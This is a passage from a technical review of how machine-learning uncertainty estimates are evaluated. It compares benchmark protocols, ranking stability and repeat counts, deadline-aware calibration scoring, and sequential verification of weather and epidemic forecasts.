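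This finding does not show that one network is as good as ten, because the simple baseline for the ensemble was the ensemble's own averaged confidence. Only two of the six models were neural networks. The test for unfamiliar records is also questionable. In the income dataset, the models trained on men and had to flag women as unfamiliar, although the researchers had removed the column for sex. A model that predicts women's incomes well should not be less certain about them.

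*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, November 2026) still states that "there is no standardized evaluation protocol". Hofman and colleagues have an interest in this claim because they propose probly as a shared standard, but current practice largely supports it. The main exception is the detection of unfamiliar images, for which *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) fixed a set of test images that other teams, including Hofman and colleagues, have since adopted.

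Even there, the reported results don't always match. On the easier unfamiliar images, a plain ResNet-50 network has an average AUROC of 0.852 in OpenOOD and 0.779 in probly. Hofman and colleagues left one of OpenOOD's three image sets out of the average and trained the network further. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who put them in one table would mistake a difference in protocol for a difference between methods.

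### Five attempts at a common test

New methods often look good because researchers tuned the older ones badly. In *Uncertainty Baselines*, Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) address this problem by publishing 83 ready-made experiments that cover 19 methods and nine tasks. For a task on diabetic eye disease, they tried 50 settings in each of two rounds and published the results so that others could tune their methods as carefully. For most of the other tasks, they refer readers to each method's original paper, so the tuning effort can still differ between methods.

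OpenOOD has stricter rules for tuning. Some earlier researchers chose their settings using the test images, which makes results too optimistic. In OpenOOD's first version, some classes of unfamiliar images appeared in both the training and the test data, so a network could learn to recognize them before the test. Zhang and colleagues now keep the unfamiliar classes for training, tuning and testing separate.

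Under these rules, OpenOOD compared about 40 methods and found no single winner. On CIFAR-10, a method based on the distance to the nearest training examples beat plain softmax at recognizing the harder unfamiliar images (an AUROC of 0.906 against 0.880), but on the full ImageNet collection it scored lower than softmax (0.711 against 0.760). ASH, which prunes the network's internal signals, scored below softmax on CIFAR-10 (0.753) and above it on ImageNet (0.782). Two of OpenOOD's six benchmarks also require a detector to accept altered images of familiar classes, such as a blurred dog, and every method performed much worse under this requirement.

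FD-Shifts, the benchmark from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, rests on the view that detecting unfamiliar images is the wrong goal if the aim is to catch a classifier's errors. Four research communities pursued that aim with separate tests and rarely compared their methods. FD-Shifts scores methods from all four by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), on corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including Bungert, who had worked on FD-Shifts, proposed a replacement for AURC.

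In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) offer a library with 26 metrics and ready-made datasets, and invite others to help "create a new standard". For unfamiliar images, they use OpenOOD's split into validation and test data. In one example, they trained a network to label the pixels of street scenes, and different metrics reached their best values at different points in training. A team that keeps the most accurate version may therefore discard the best-calibrated one, so a protocol must specify how to choose the final version of a network.

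Their results also show that a common library doesn't prevent reporting errors. They report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01% for an image classifier, but with tens of thousands of test images, chance alone would produce an ECE of a few tenths of a percentage point. The figure is almost certainly the fraction 0.01, or 1%, with a percent sign added by mistake.

Probly covers more kinds of uncertainty estimate than the other four, including credal sets, which are sets of plausible probability distributions. It also includes data with many human labels per image, which bring researchers closer to the true uncertainty. For example, its microscope images of mouse bone have about 15 annotations each, which show how much experts disagree. Hofman and colleagues used these annotations to check conformal sets built for 90% coverage. The sets reached about 90% coverage on average, but only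 74% to 79% of the individual images had a set that contained at least 90% of the experts' votes, a shortfall that ordinary test data with one label per image cannot show directly.

The table shows what each of the five fixes. Blank cells are undetermined.

| | Uncertainty Baselines | OpenOOD v1.5 | FD-Shifts | Torch-Uncertainty | probly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | vary by task; for ImageNet, corrupted, difficult and newly collected photographs | unfamiliar classes; in two of six benchmarks, also altered and newly collected photographs | corruptions, new subtypes, new classes | corruptions, unfamiliar classes | unfamiliar classes |
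| Tuning data | documented, but rules vary by method | separate validation images | | fixed splits | validation split; settings published |
| Metrics | at least 5 per task | 3 | AURC as main score | 26 | vary by task |
| Repeats | several | 3, except on full ImageNet | | 3 | 3 to 10 |
| Computing cost | prediction time | not scored | | number of weights and operations | training hours reported, not scored |
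| Order in time | no | no | no | no | one case study |
| Deadline | no | no | no | no | no |
| Label delay | no | no | no | no | no |

The last three rows list the conditions of live use. Only probly comes close to testing them, with a case study that follows one model through a data stream whose distribution suddenly changes. The case study doesn't compare methods, and the model gets each true label immediately after its prediction. The reported prediction times and operation counts don't show whether a method can meet a deadline either. Nado and colleagues measure prediction time, but it depends on the hardware, so their figures don't apply to a hospital's computer. The number of operations is the same on every machine, but it doesn't show whether the answer will arrive within two seconds.

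### One estimate for several tasks

A single ranking of methods makes sense only if the best method for one task is also good for the others. A 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, subtitled "Specialized uncertainties for specialized tasks", examines whether this holds. Hofman and colleagues, who describe that benchmark as one of the studies closest to their own, report ImageNet results where it does not. The first column of figures below is the area under a curve of accuracy as the model rejects more of its uncertain cases. The other two are AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar images. Higher is better in all three.

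| Method | Rejecting uncertain cases | Harder unfamiliar images | Easier unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Laplace method | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Credal sets from relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |

The deep ensemble is the best of these at rejecting uncertain cases, and the credal method is the best at detecting unfamiliar images. The Laplace method is worse than a plain network at the first task but better at the second. Combining the three columns into one ranking requires deciding how much each task counts, just as choosing a proper scoring rule implicitly sets how much each kind of error matters.

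The table also makes a single uncertainty estimate look better than it is, because most of the methods supply two. Hofman and colleagues use total uncertainty to reject cases and epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar images. A radiologist who sees only one of these numbers would not get the best results in both columns.

Their third task, active learning, uses uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. On two tabular datasets, no method beat a plain network trained on the examples where its top two probabilities were closest, although epistemic uncertainty should in theory be ideal for this task. Most methods didn't beat a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. On photographs, ensembles did better than the plain network, mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Hofman and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from one dataset or one type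 of data.

### How stable a ranking is

Even with one task and one metric, a ranking of methods may depend on which examples are in the training data. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for small training sets in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They compared six methods: a plain network that predicts a mean and a variance, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, variational inference, conformal prediction and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training.

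The data were one synthetic and four public regression datasets. For each training size from 30 to 500 examples, Zhan and colleagues drew 50 random training sets, trained every method from scratch on each and scored it on the same test data. Their main metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. They then modelled the score of method m on training set i as

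y_{m,i} = μ_m + γ_i + ε_{m,i}

where μ_m is the method's average score, γ_i is the effect of an easy or difficult training set on all methods, and ε_{m,i} is noise whose variance σ_m² differs between methods. From the 50 results, the model gives a probability that one method's average score is better than another's. The table shows the probability that dropout beats a deep ensemble.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
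|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | too little data |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | too little data | too little data |

On the synthetic data, the probability rises from 0.014 at 30 examples to 1.000 at 50. On the energy data, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. At every training size, the ensemble leads on the yacht data and dropout leads on the robot-arm data. No training size therefore makes the ranking reliable across all five datasets.

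The synthetic reversal is visible in Zhan and colleagues' own average scores, although they say that such scores hide it. The ensemble leads by 0.223 to 0.240 at 30 examples, and dropout leads by 0.192 to 0.206 at 50. Unlike the averages alone, the probabilities show how far to trust such a lead.

A probability near one doesn't rule out a flaw in the experiment. On the robot-arm data, the ensemble's average CRPS worsened from 0.466 with 100 training examples to 0.537 with 500. More data should not make a well-trained ensemble worse, so dropout's certain win there may be due to poor training of the ensemble. On the concrete data, coverage of the 90% conformal intervals fell from 93% with 30 examples to 59% with 500. The conformal guarantee makes coverage this low practically impossible when the test and training records are exchangeable, so either the split contains an unnoticed distribution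 shift or the implementation departs from the usual procedure.

The study also left out failed training runs. SWAG worked in only 58% of its runs with 30 synthetic examples, and its scores come only from those successful runs. Leaving out failures is reasonable for studying the method's uncertainty estimates, but a hospital would want to know about the other 42%. A protocol needs a rule for failed runs, because leaving them out favors unreliable methods.

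### How many repeats are enough

Fifty training sets can show which method is better on average, but most researchers run far fewer. Zhan and colleagues therefore compute a minimum detectable difference. This is the smallest true gap for which a single new run of each method has an 80% chance of putting the better one ahead:

MDD = 0.84 · σ_pred, where σ_pred² = Var(μ_A − μ_B) + σ_A² + σ_B²

The factor 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The variance term is the remaining uncertainty about the average gap, and the other two terms are the noise in one run of each method. "Detect" here means only that the better method comes out ahead, by any margin.

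With 50 synthetic examples, the minimum detectable difference is 0.021, but the gap between dropout and the ensemble is only 0.015. A single new run of each would therefore have only a 72% chance of putting dropout ahead, although dropout is almost certainly better on average. Reaching 80% takes at least 200 training examples.

Zhan and colleagues don't calculate how many repeats a protocol needs, but their figures allow an estimate. Averaging over R independent training sets divides the noise variance by R. If Δ is the true gap and σ is the noise in the difference between two single runs, the better method has the better average with a probability of about

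Φ(Δ√R / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0.015 and σ = 0.025, three repeats give a probability of 85% and eight give 95%. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a researcher would need about 22. Halving the gap would multiply these numbers by four.

Sometimes two methods score so closely that no realistic number of runs can show which is better. With 200 examples of concrete, the average scores were 0.423 for dropout and 0.422 for the ensemble, and single runs varied by about 0.05. Separating them would take thousands of runs, and the difference would be too small to matter to an engineer. A protocol should let such a comparison end in a tie.

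The three repeats common in larger benchmarks may be enough. In probly's test of rejecting uncertain ImageNet cases, the ensemble's lead over the plain network was 0.008, while repeated runs of each varied by less than 0.001. But those runs changed only the random seed, which controls things like the starting weights and the order of the data, so they don't show how much the lead would vary with a new collection of photographs. Even the 50 training sets in Zhan and colleagues' study understate the variation from new data at the larger sizes. For the concrete dataset, each set of 500 records came from the same pool of 721, so any two sets had about 350 records in common.

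The number of repeats needed also depends on the metric. With 50 synthetic examples, the coverage of dropout's intervals varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between single runs could easily be due to chance. A protocol could therefore replace a fixed number of repeats with a rule that teams repeat the training until the uncertainty in the difference is small enough for a decision or they reach a computing limit.

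More repeats on the same dataset can't resolve conflicting results from different datasets. Another 50 training sets from the yacht data would make the ensemble's lead there more certain, but dropout would still lead on the robot arm. To recommend a method for data outside the benchmark, its designers have to use part of their computing time on more datasets, even if that leaves fewer repeats for each.

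## Uncertainty estimates that must arrive before a deadline

None of the shared benchmarks has a deadline, so a slow method scores as well as a fast one that gives the same output. Computing an uncertainty estimate takes time, memory and energy, all of which are limited in a deployed system such as a car or a battery-powered sensor.

### What an estimate costs

Suppose one pass through a network takes time t and energy e, and its weights take up memory w.

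| Method | Time on one processor | Time with enough processors | Energy | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with or without temperature scaling | t | t | e | w |
| Single-pass methods such as SNGP | about t | about t | about e | slightly over w |
| Monte Carlo dropout, T passes | T × t | t | T × e | w per processor |
| Deep ensemble, M networks | M × t | t | M × e | M × w |

Extra processors shorten the wait but save no energy, because the total computation stays the same. An ensemble of M models also takes M times as much compute to train as a single model.

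*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Dipta et al., 2026) ran language classifiers with dropout 3, 5 or 10 times per text and found that calibration improved little after five passes. In this method, each pass reduces the influence of words whose internal representation varied in earlier passes, so the passes have to run one after another, however many processors are available.

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one pass through the network. The network outputs the parameters of a function that rates how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is, and the spread of that function indicates lack of knowledge. Adopting the method takes about ten lines of code in the training loss, but a company with a trained network has to retrain it.

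### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time between an input and its answer, while throughput is the number of answers per second. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) timed an ordinary image classifier on a desktop graphics processor (GPU). The classifier took 38.7 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images, which is about 1,650 images a second, or 0.6 milliseconds per image. But each image waits the full 38.7 milliseconds for its answer, because all 64 finish together. A camera recording 30 frames a second would also need 2.1 seconds to fill the batch.

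Large GPUs, such as those in data centres, reach such figures by processing many images at once. A single image leaves much of the chip idle, and a small device lacks those parallel units. Dividing the time for a batch of 64 images by 64 therefore gives a poor estimate of how long a small device takes on one input, so engineers have to time that case directly.

Software also affects how quickly a detector runs. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, found that many object detection programs favor throughput over latency. They cut one detector's time from 78 to 57 milliseconds by moving image preparation, such as resizing, to the GPU, without changing the network.

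An average run time also hides the slowest answers, which are the ones that miss a deadline. Li and colleagues measured run times with a standard deviation of up to 11% of the mean. Some detectors take longer when a scene has many objects, and a crowded scene usually lasts for many frames, so late answers may cluster on busy streets, where they do the most harm.

An ensemble on parallel processors has to wait for its slowest member. If each of five networks independently misses the deadline on 1% of frames, the ensemble misses it on 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. If crowded scenes slow all five at once, the ensemble's miss rate is closer to 1%.

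### A test on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers, the small chips in appliances and sensors, have too little memory for many of these methods. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested a single-pass method on two boards, one with hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and the other with tens. The method keeps a short history of the network's outputs, 16 steps for images and 20 for sound. It combines four signals into one uncertainty score: changes in the probabilities, the network's internal features and the predicted label, and low confidence in the current prediction.

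The method ran 30% to 45% faster than deep ensembles and early-exit networks, which make extra predictions from intermediate layers, and typically took up 50% to 60% less storage. On the smaller board, some competing methods did not fit in memory. The modest gain in speed suggests that the ensembles had fewer than five members or used smaller networks.

Lamaakal and colleagues also tested the method on a stream of ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs, which is closer to live use than a shuffled test set, and scored how well it detected drops in accuracy. However, their image collections consist of unrelated photographs, which lack the continuity of a camera feed. The device abstains when its score is high compared with earlier scores. This rule needs no labels, but it only controls how often the device abstains and doesn't limit its error rate. If every input became harder, the threshold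 would rise along with the scores.

Their timings are averages over 1,000 single inputs, with interrupts switched off. Interrupts are signals that make a chip pause one task to run another, so they can cause some of the longest delays in live use.

### Why published costs are hard to compare

Each study measures computation differently. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2024) expresses a method's running time as a multiple of the plain network's, rounded up to a whole number. Others, such as Torch-Uncertainty, count operations.

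| Study | Unit of cost | Inputs timed together | Hardware | Parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | milliseconds per image | 1 | desktop GPU | one GPU job at a time; unlimited GPUs in a simulation |
| Alfarra and colleagues | multiples of the plain network's time | 64 for most methods | not part of the unit | a second network runs free of charge |
| Sreeram and colleagues | milliseconds per batch | 64 | desktop GPU | one network at a time |
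| Lamaakal and colleagues | milliseconds per input | 1 | two microcontrollers | none |

Reported figures differ even for the same method. Alfarra and colleagues give Tent, which adjusts a network to new data, a slowdown factor of 3. Sreeram and colleagues measured 97 milliseconds for Tent, or 2.4 times the plain network's time. Rounding up could explain the difference, but it also means that reducing the factor from 3.0 to 2.1 would not change the reported figure.

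### A camera with 30 frames a second

A camera delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds. One network takes 25 milliseconds per frame, so it finishes before the next frame arrives. Five such networks run in sequence take 125 milliseconds. If the processor then skips to the newest frame, it handles about one frame in four.

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.9 metres in the 125 milliseconds it takes for an uncertainty estimate to arrive. That estimate remains the newest available until the next one is ready. By then, the frame it was computed from can be 275 milliseconds old, in which case the vehicle has moved 4.1 metres since the frame was captured.

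Suppose the networks estimate the probability that the lane ahead is blocked, which is true in 20% of frames. In an offline test, the ensemble has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.08, while the single network has 0.06 and 0.10. On the road, the car uses a constant forecast of 20% for every frame whose estimate is missing or late. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If late and punctual frames are otherwise alike, the average Brier scores (lower is better) are:

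| Arrangement | Time per frame | Frames processed | Score with a 150 ms budget | Score with a 33 ms budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one processor | 25 ms | all | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Ensemble, one processor | 125 ms | 27% | 0.139 | 0.160 |
| Ensemble, four processors taking turns | 125 ms | all | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| Ensemble, five processors with one network each | 25 ms | all | 0.080 | 0.080 |

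On one processor, the ensemble scores worse than the single network despite its better calibration. It would still score worse, at 0.117, even if it were right about every frame it handled.

Four processors can take turns, each running the whole ensemble on every fourth frame. This restores the throughput but doesn't reduce the latency, so the ensemble outperforms the single network with a budget of 150 milliseconds, but its estimates arrive too late to use with a budget of 33. Five processors that each run one network meet both budgets. Either arrangement runs 150 passes a second instead of 30, so it uses about five times as much energy as the single network.

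### Streaming perception

Li and colleagues built a charge for lateness into a test of object detectors on street video. A program may read any frame that has already arrived, and may post a new answer whenever it has one. Thirty times a second, the benchmark compares the latest posted answer with the true positions of cars, people and other objects at that moment. If answer j appears at time s_j, the answer scored at time t is

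φ(t) = the largest j for which s_j < t

A slow program can take part, but its old answers count for all the frames that arrive in the meantime.

The most accurate detector took 700 milliseconds per frame, and its average precision (higher is better) fell from 38.0 offline to 6.2 in real time. A detector fast enough to keep up with the camera scored 6.0 because it was inaccurate to begin with. The best detector was between the two in speed, taking 57 milliseconds per frame and scoring 12.0. Better scheduling and forecasting where each object would be by the time of scoring raised the best result to 17.8.

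*DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector trained to forecast exactly one frame ahead can fail when run times vary and processing takes longer than one frame.

Average precision uses a detector's confidences only to put its detections in order, so it does not measure calibration.

### Adapting to new data against the clock

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to new, unlabelled data while it is in use. Researchers had usually tested it by holding back each new batch of data until the network had finished adjusting to the last one. Alfarra and colleagues instead release batches at a constant pace, set to the speed of the network without adaptation. A method that takes k times as long adapts on only one batch in k. The most recently adapted network makes predictions for the batches in between without adapting further.

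They tested this rule on the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C. The average error rate of SAR, a method from 2023, rose from 56.2% without time pressure to 63.4% with it. SHOT, from 2020, went from 59.9% to 59.1%, which made it more accurate than SAR under time pressure. DDA, which cleans up each image before classifying it, was 810 times slower than the plain network. Its error rate rose from 64.4% to 82.0%, the same as with no adaptation.

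The methods' ranking also depended on the speed of the stream. Of five methods tested at several speeds, SHOT was the worst when batches arrived at an eighth of full speed or slower, and second best at half speed or faster.

Sreeram and colleagues object that the second network hides the cost of being busy, since every input still gets an answer. Their *Tempora* framework uses milliseconds and has three separate rules:

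- With hard deadlines, batches arrive at a fixed interval and one can wait in a buffer. A newer batch replaces the waiting one, and a lost batch counts as wrong. The score is the share of batches served times the accuracy on them.
- With impatient users, every batch gets an answer, but its accuracy is multiplied by 1/(1 + d/(T − λ)). Here d is the extra delay, λ is the plain network's time and T is the response time at which an answer loses half its value.
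- With a limited budget, the network adapts until it has used up a fixed amount of extra computing time, and then stays as it is.

The table shows the effect of hard deadlines when batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, just slowly enough for the plain network to keep up.

| Method | Accuracy without a deadline | Batches served | Accuracy on served batches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMF | 49.1% | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
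| ETA | 48.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| AdaBN | 31.7% | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| No adaptation | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

ETA would need 75% accuracy on the batches it serves to match AdaBN. CMF was the best method on 10 of the 15 corruptions without time pressure, but across all three rules it won 29 of 240 comparisons and did worse than no adaptation in 79. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the ranking under hard deadlines nearly matched the offline ranking, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97, compared with −0.19 at full speed.

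Small details of the rules can decide the winner. AdaBN takes 41.1 milliseconds per batch, about one millisecond too long. It came first with the buffer, but under a stricter rule without one, modelled on Alfarra and colleagues' test, it lost every second batch and came third.

Neither test evaluates uncertainty estimates. This is a serious omission for adaptation methods, because several of them, including Tent and SAR, work by making the network's predictions less spread out. They do this without checking whether the predictions are right, so accuracy and overconfidence could rise together.

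### A calibration score with a deadline

A robot experiment from November 2026 comes closer. In *Time-Indexed Skill Success Models for Latency-Aware Skill Selection and Timing*, Omidi, Leva and Vaughan (2026) trained models to predict whether a robot arm would catch a sliding puck. A conventional model predicts success as if the arm moved at once, while theirs takes the delay as an input. For one way of grasping the puck, the conventional model had an ECE of 0.239 and a Brier score of 0.241 on delayed launches. The model that included the delay had an ECE of 0.009 and a Brier score of 0.075.

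No single temperature suited the conventional model both with and without launch delays. Refitting the temperature on delayed launches halved the model's ECE on those launches, but raised it from about 0.01 to at least 0.13 on launches without delay. When the researchers froze the simulated world while the robot computed, as an offline test does, they overstated success by up to 23 percentage points.

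They also tested a real arm that catches a rolling ball. Of 35 launches that started 0.2 seconds late, 63% succeeded. The conventional model had predicted 99% success on average, and the new model 56%. The test covered one skill on one day. When the conventional model was given a physical forecast of the ball's position at launch, it did slightly better than the new model, so good calibration required a prediction about the moment when the arm would start to move, but not a special network.

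Omidi and colleagues chose the delays themselves and did not compare uncertainty methods by their own run times. A score that did so could average over all n inputs:

S(τ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the estimate for input i if it arrives within the time budget τ, and otherwise a fallback forecast fixed in advance. yᵢ is the outcome at the moment the system acts. The camera table is scored this way, with a fallback of 20%. The score is still a proper scoring rule, because the stated probability affects neither the timing nor the fallback.

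ECE cannot replace the Brier score in this formula, because a system that missed every deadline would always forecast the base rate of 20% and have an ECE of zero. Leaving out late inputs would also hide missed deadlines, since the slow ensemble would keep its offline ECE of 0.02. It is therefore best to report calibration only for answers that arrive on time, grouped by delay, along with the share of answers that do.

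The fallback should match what the system does when it has no estimate, such as braking or using the previous answer. *Black-Box Edge AI Model Selection with Conformal Latency and Accuracy Guarantees* (2025) avoids this choice by setting two limits, one on the expected loss of a model's prediction sets and one on the probability of a missed deadline. It then uses calibration data to select a model that meets both. The guarantee covers new inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it could fail if a model calibrated on quiet streets were used in rush-hour traffic.

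### Whether faster hardware makes the score obsolete

Any ranking that depends on a deadline can change when a new chip comes out. A processor five times as fast would run the ensemble in the camera example in 25 milliseconds and reverse the result. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that the streaming task becomes easy once a detector finishes each frame before the next arrives. Sreeram and colleagues warn against applying their rankings to other hardware.

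Specialized chips may speed up uncertainty estimates. Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell (2025), in *Digital Methods to Quantify Sensor Output Uncertainty in Real Time*, used processors that carry a probability distribution through each calculation. For a thermal camera, the slower of their two chips was 43 times faster than equally accurate repeated simulation. It still needed almost five seconds per pixel, or about an hour for all 768 pixels. Both researchers have a commercial interest in the technology.

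Faster chips do not necessarily remove the time pressure, because developers can use the extra speed to run larger models. When Li and colleagues switched to a faster GPU, the best setting for their detector became one that required more computation. Adding processors also has limits. With unlimited GPUs of the original speed, their best streaming score was 20.3, far below 38.0, because each frame still took time to process.

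Researchers can also keep the predictions separate from the timing. Li and colleagues recorded how long each step took and used a simulation to predict the score on the faster GPU. The simulation gave 12.652, and the measured score was 12.645. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly lets users set the test intervals to suit their hardware. If a benchmark publishes every prediction, anyone with timings from a new chip can recalculate the score of a fixed network. Adaptation methods would need a new run, because they would learn from more batches on a faster chip, which would change their predictions.

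## Scoring predictions in sequence as outcomes arrive

Uncertainty estimates that arrive on time can still become unreliable as the data change. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples gets a laboratory result for every patient by the next morning. It can then score each day's predictions, in the order patients arrived, before making the next day's. If the scanner's software update in March ruins the calibration, the scores will worsen from March onwards, a change that shuffling the test set would hide.

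### The prequential principle

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed judging statistical methods by scoring their predictions in sequence, and called the approach prequential, a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". At each step, a forecaster uses the data so far to predict the next outcome and then observes it. In *Prequential Analysis*, Dawid compares this to cross-validation, in which a model predicts each part of a dataset after training on the rest. In both, no outcome contributes to its own forecast. But cross-validation may use June's patients to predict outcomes for the previous January's, whereas a hospital has only past data when it makes a prediction.

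*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) turns the idea into a rule, the weak prequential principle, which says that a measure of a forecaster's success may depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not on the strategy behind them. Suppose a weather model assumes that each summer is either wet, with rain on 90% of days, or dry, with rain on 10%, and that both are equally likely. Its overall probability of rain on 1 August is 50%, but after a wet July it issues a forecast close to 90% for that day, and only that forecast counts towards its score.

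The hospital can therefore compare an ensemble, a temperature-scaled network and a radiologist's probability estimates without knowing how any of them works. Running a new network over last year's images in date order is a weaker test, because a developer who already knows that year's outcomes can choose settings that fit them.

Dawid and Vovk require that at least 99% of 99% intervals contain the outcome in the long run. They also require the same of subsequences of cases, if the rule for selecting a case uses only what the forecaster knew before the outcome. Such a rule can select all scans of children or every scan that follows a miss, but not all scans that the network got wrong.

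For probabilities, one of their tests compares the number of events with the sum of the forecasts. Suppose 100 patients each get a 50% probability of pneumonia and 60 turn out to have it. That is 10 more than forecast, and the standard deviation implied by the forecasts is √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = 5. Correct forecasts would produce an excess this large only about 3% of the time. The patients' outcomes need not be independent, since each forecast can take earlier outcomes into account. But the judge has to decide in advance when to stop and run the test.

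### Monthly scores for weather ensembles

Weather services score their forecasts in sequence under international rules. A weather ensemble is several runs of a physical model, usually from slightly different starting conditions. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, has a lead centre that collects verification results for these ensembles every month. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Guideline on the exchange and use of EPS verification results* (2024) lists 13 forecasting centres, including the European, American and Chinese ones. Under a 2016 draft of the WMO manual, centres running global ensembles "shall" supply these statistics.

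The rules fix the quantities to be scored, such as air pressure at sea level, and thresholds, such as more than 10 millimetres of rain in 24 hours. They also divide the world into the tropics and the two hemispheres outside them. Each centre reports the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the ensemble's spread and the error of its average. A sample table for January 2009 covers the Japanese ensemble's forecasts of the height of a pressure level over the northern hemisphere. The ensemble's CRPS is 5.3 metres one day ahead and 44.6 metres nine days ahead, compared with 7.1 and 63.2 metres for a single run of the same model, so the ensemble adds information at both lead times.

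Centres also report how often each event occurred, grouped by how many ensemble members predicted it. In a sample from October 2003, unusually high pressure occurred in 30% of the places where 13 of 25 members (52%) had predicted it for the next day, and in 97% of the places where all 25 had. Anyone can use such a table to check calibration without access to the model.

The guideline calls for verifying the complete system in the form the centre advises people to use. If a centre recommends combining its last two ensemble runs, it must score the combination. It must also score the raw ensemble, without any later recalibration. These two requirements would conflict for a hospital that shows its radiologists temperature-scaled probabilities, and the hospital should score the scaled probabilities.

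### Weekly scores for epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting has developed a similar practice through hubs, which are shared archives where research teams submit forecasts in a common format. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started its influenza hub, FluSight, in 2013 and a COVID-19 hub, with a university laboratory, in April 2020. By May 2022, the COVID-19 archive held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and code, so they were judged only on the forecasts they submitted.

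Teams typically submit a median and several intervals for each future week. Log loss needs a full distribution, so it doesn't work for this format. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score (WIS) as an alternative. An interval from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α scores

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

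Suppose a team's 95% interval for next week's admissions runs from 100 to 200, and 220 patients arrive. The interval's score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed, or 100 + 40 × 20 = 900, and lower is better. An interval from 50 to 250 would have contained the outcome and scored 200, its width. The weighted interval score (WIS) is a weighted average of the scores for all the team's intervals and the error of its median. It approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

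*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks and 55 locations. An ensemble of all eligible forecasts was more accurate than any contributing model.

Sequential scoring has also exposed overconfidence. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that FluSight's 95% intervals for national hospital admissions covered 80.8%, 90.7% and 91.7% of outcomes in three successive seasons. The first figure is based on only 52 forecasts, of which 42 were covered, and up to four of the forecasts are for the same week, so it is much weaker evidence than 52 separate cases would be. The far more numerous forecasts for individual states and territories had nearly the same coverage, at 81.2%, 92.1% and 91.4%.

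Frutos and colleagues also tried giving more weight to teams with good recent scores. A median weighted by scores from the previous six weeks had a WIS 9% better than the unweighted median in 2023–24, but 8% worse in 2024–25. Anyone who tested only on the first season would have chosen the method that did worse in the second.

Coverage is worst when cases or admissions change quickly. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports this pattern across 9.7 million forecasts. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only one model's 95% intervals covered more than 80% of outcomes between October and January of the second season, when admissions rose sharply and peaked and hospitals most needed the forecasts.

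### What made a common standard possible

Both fields fix their targets in advance. An epidemic hub specifies the quantity, places, weeks and format, and its software can reject files that don't conform. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes shared tools for this that nearly two dozen hubs use. Organizers can also fix the scoring rules. For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, researchers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts.

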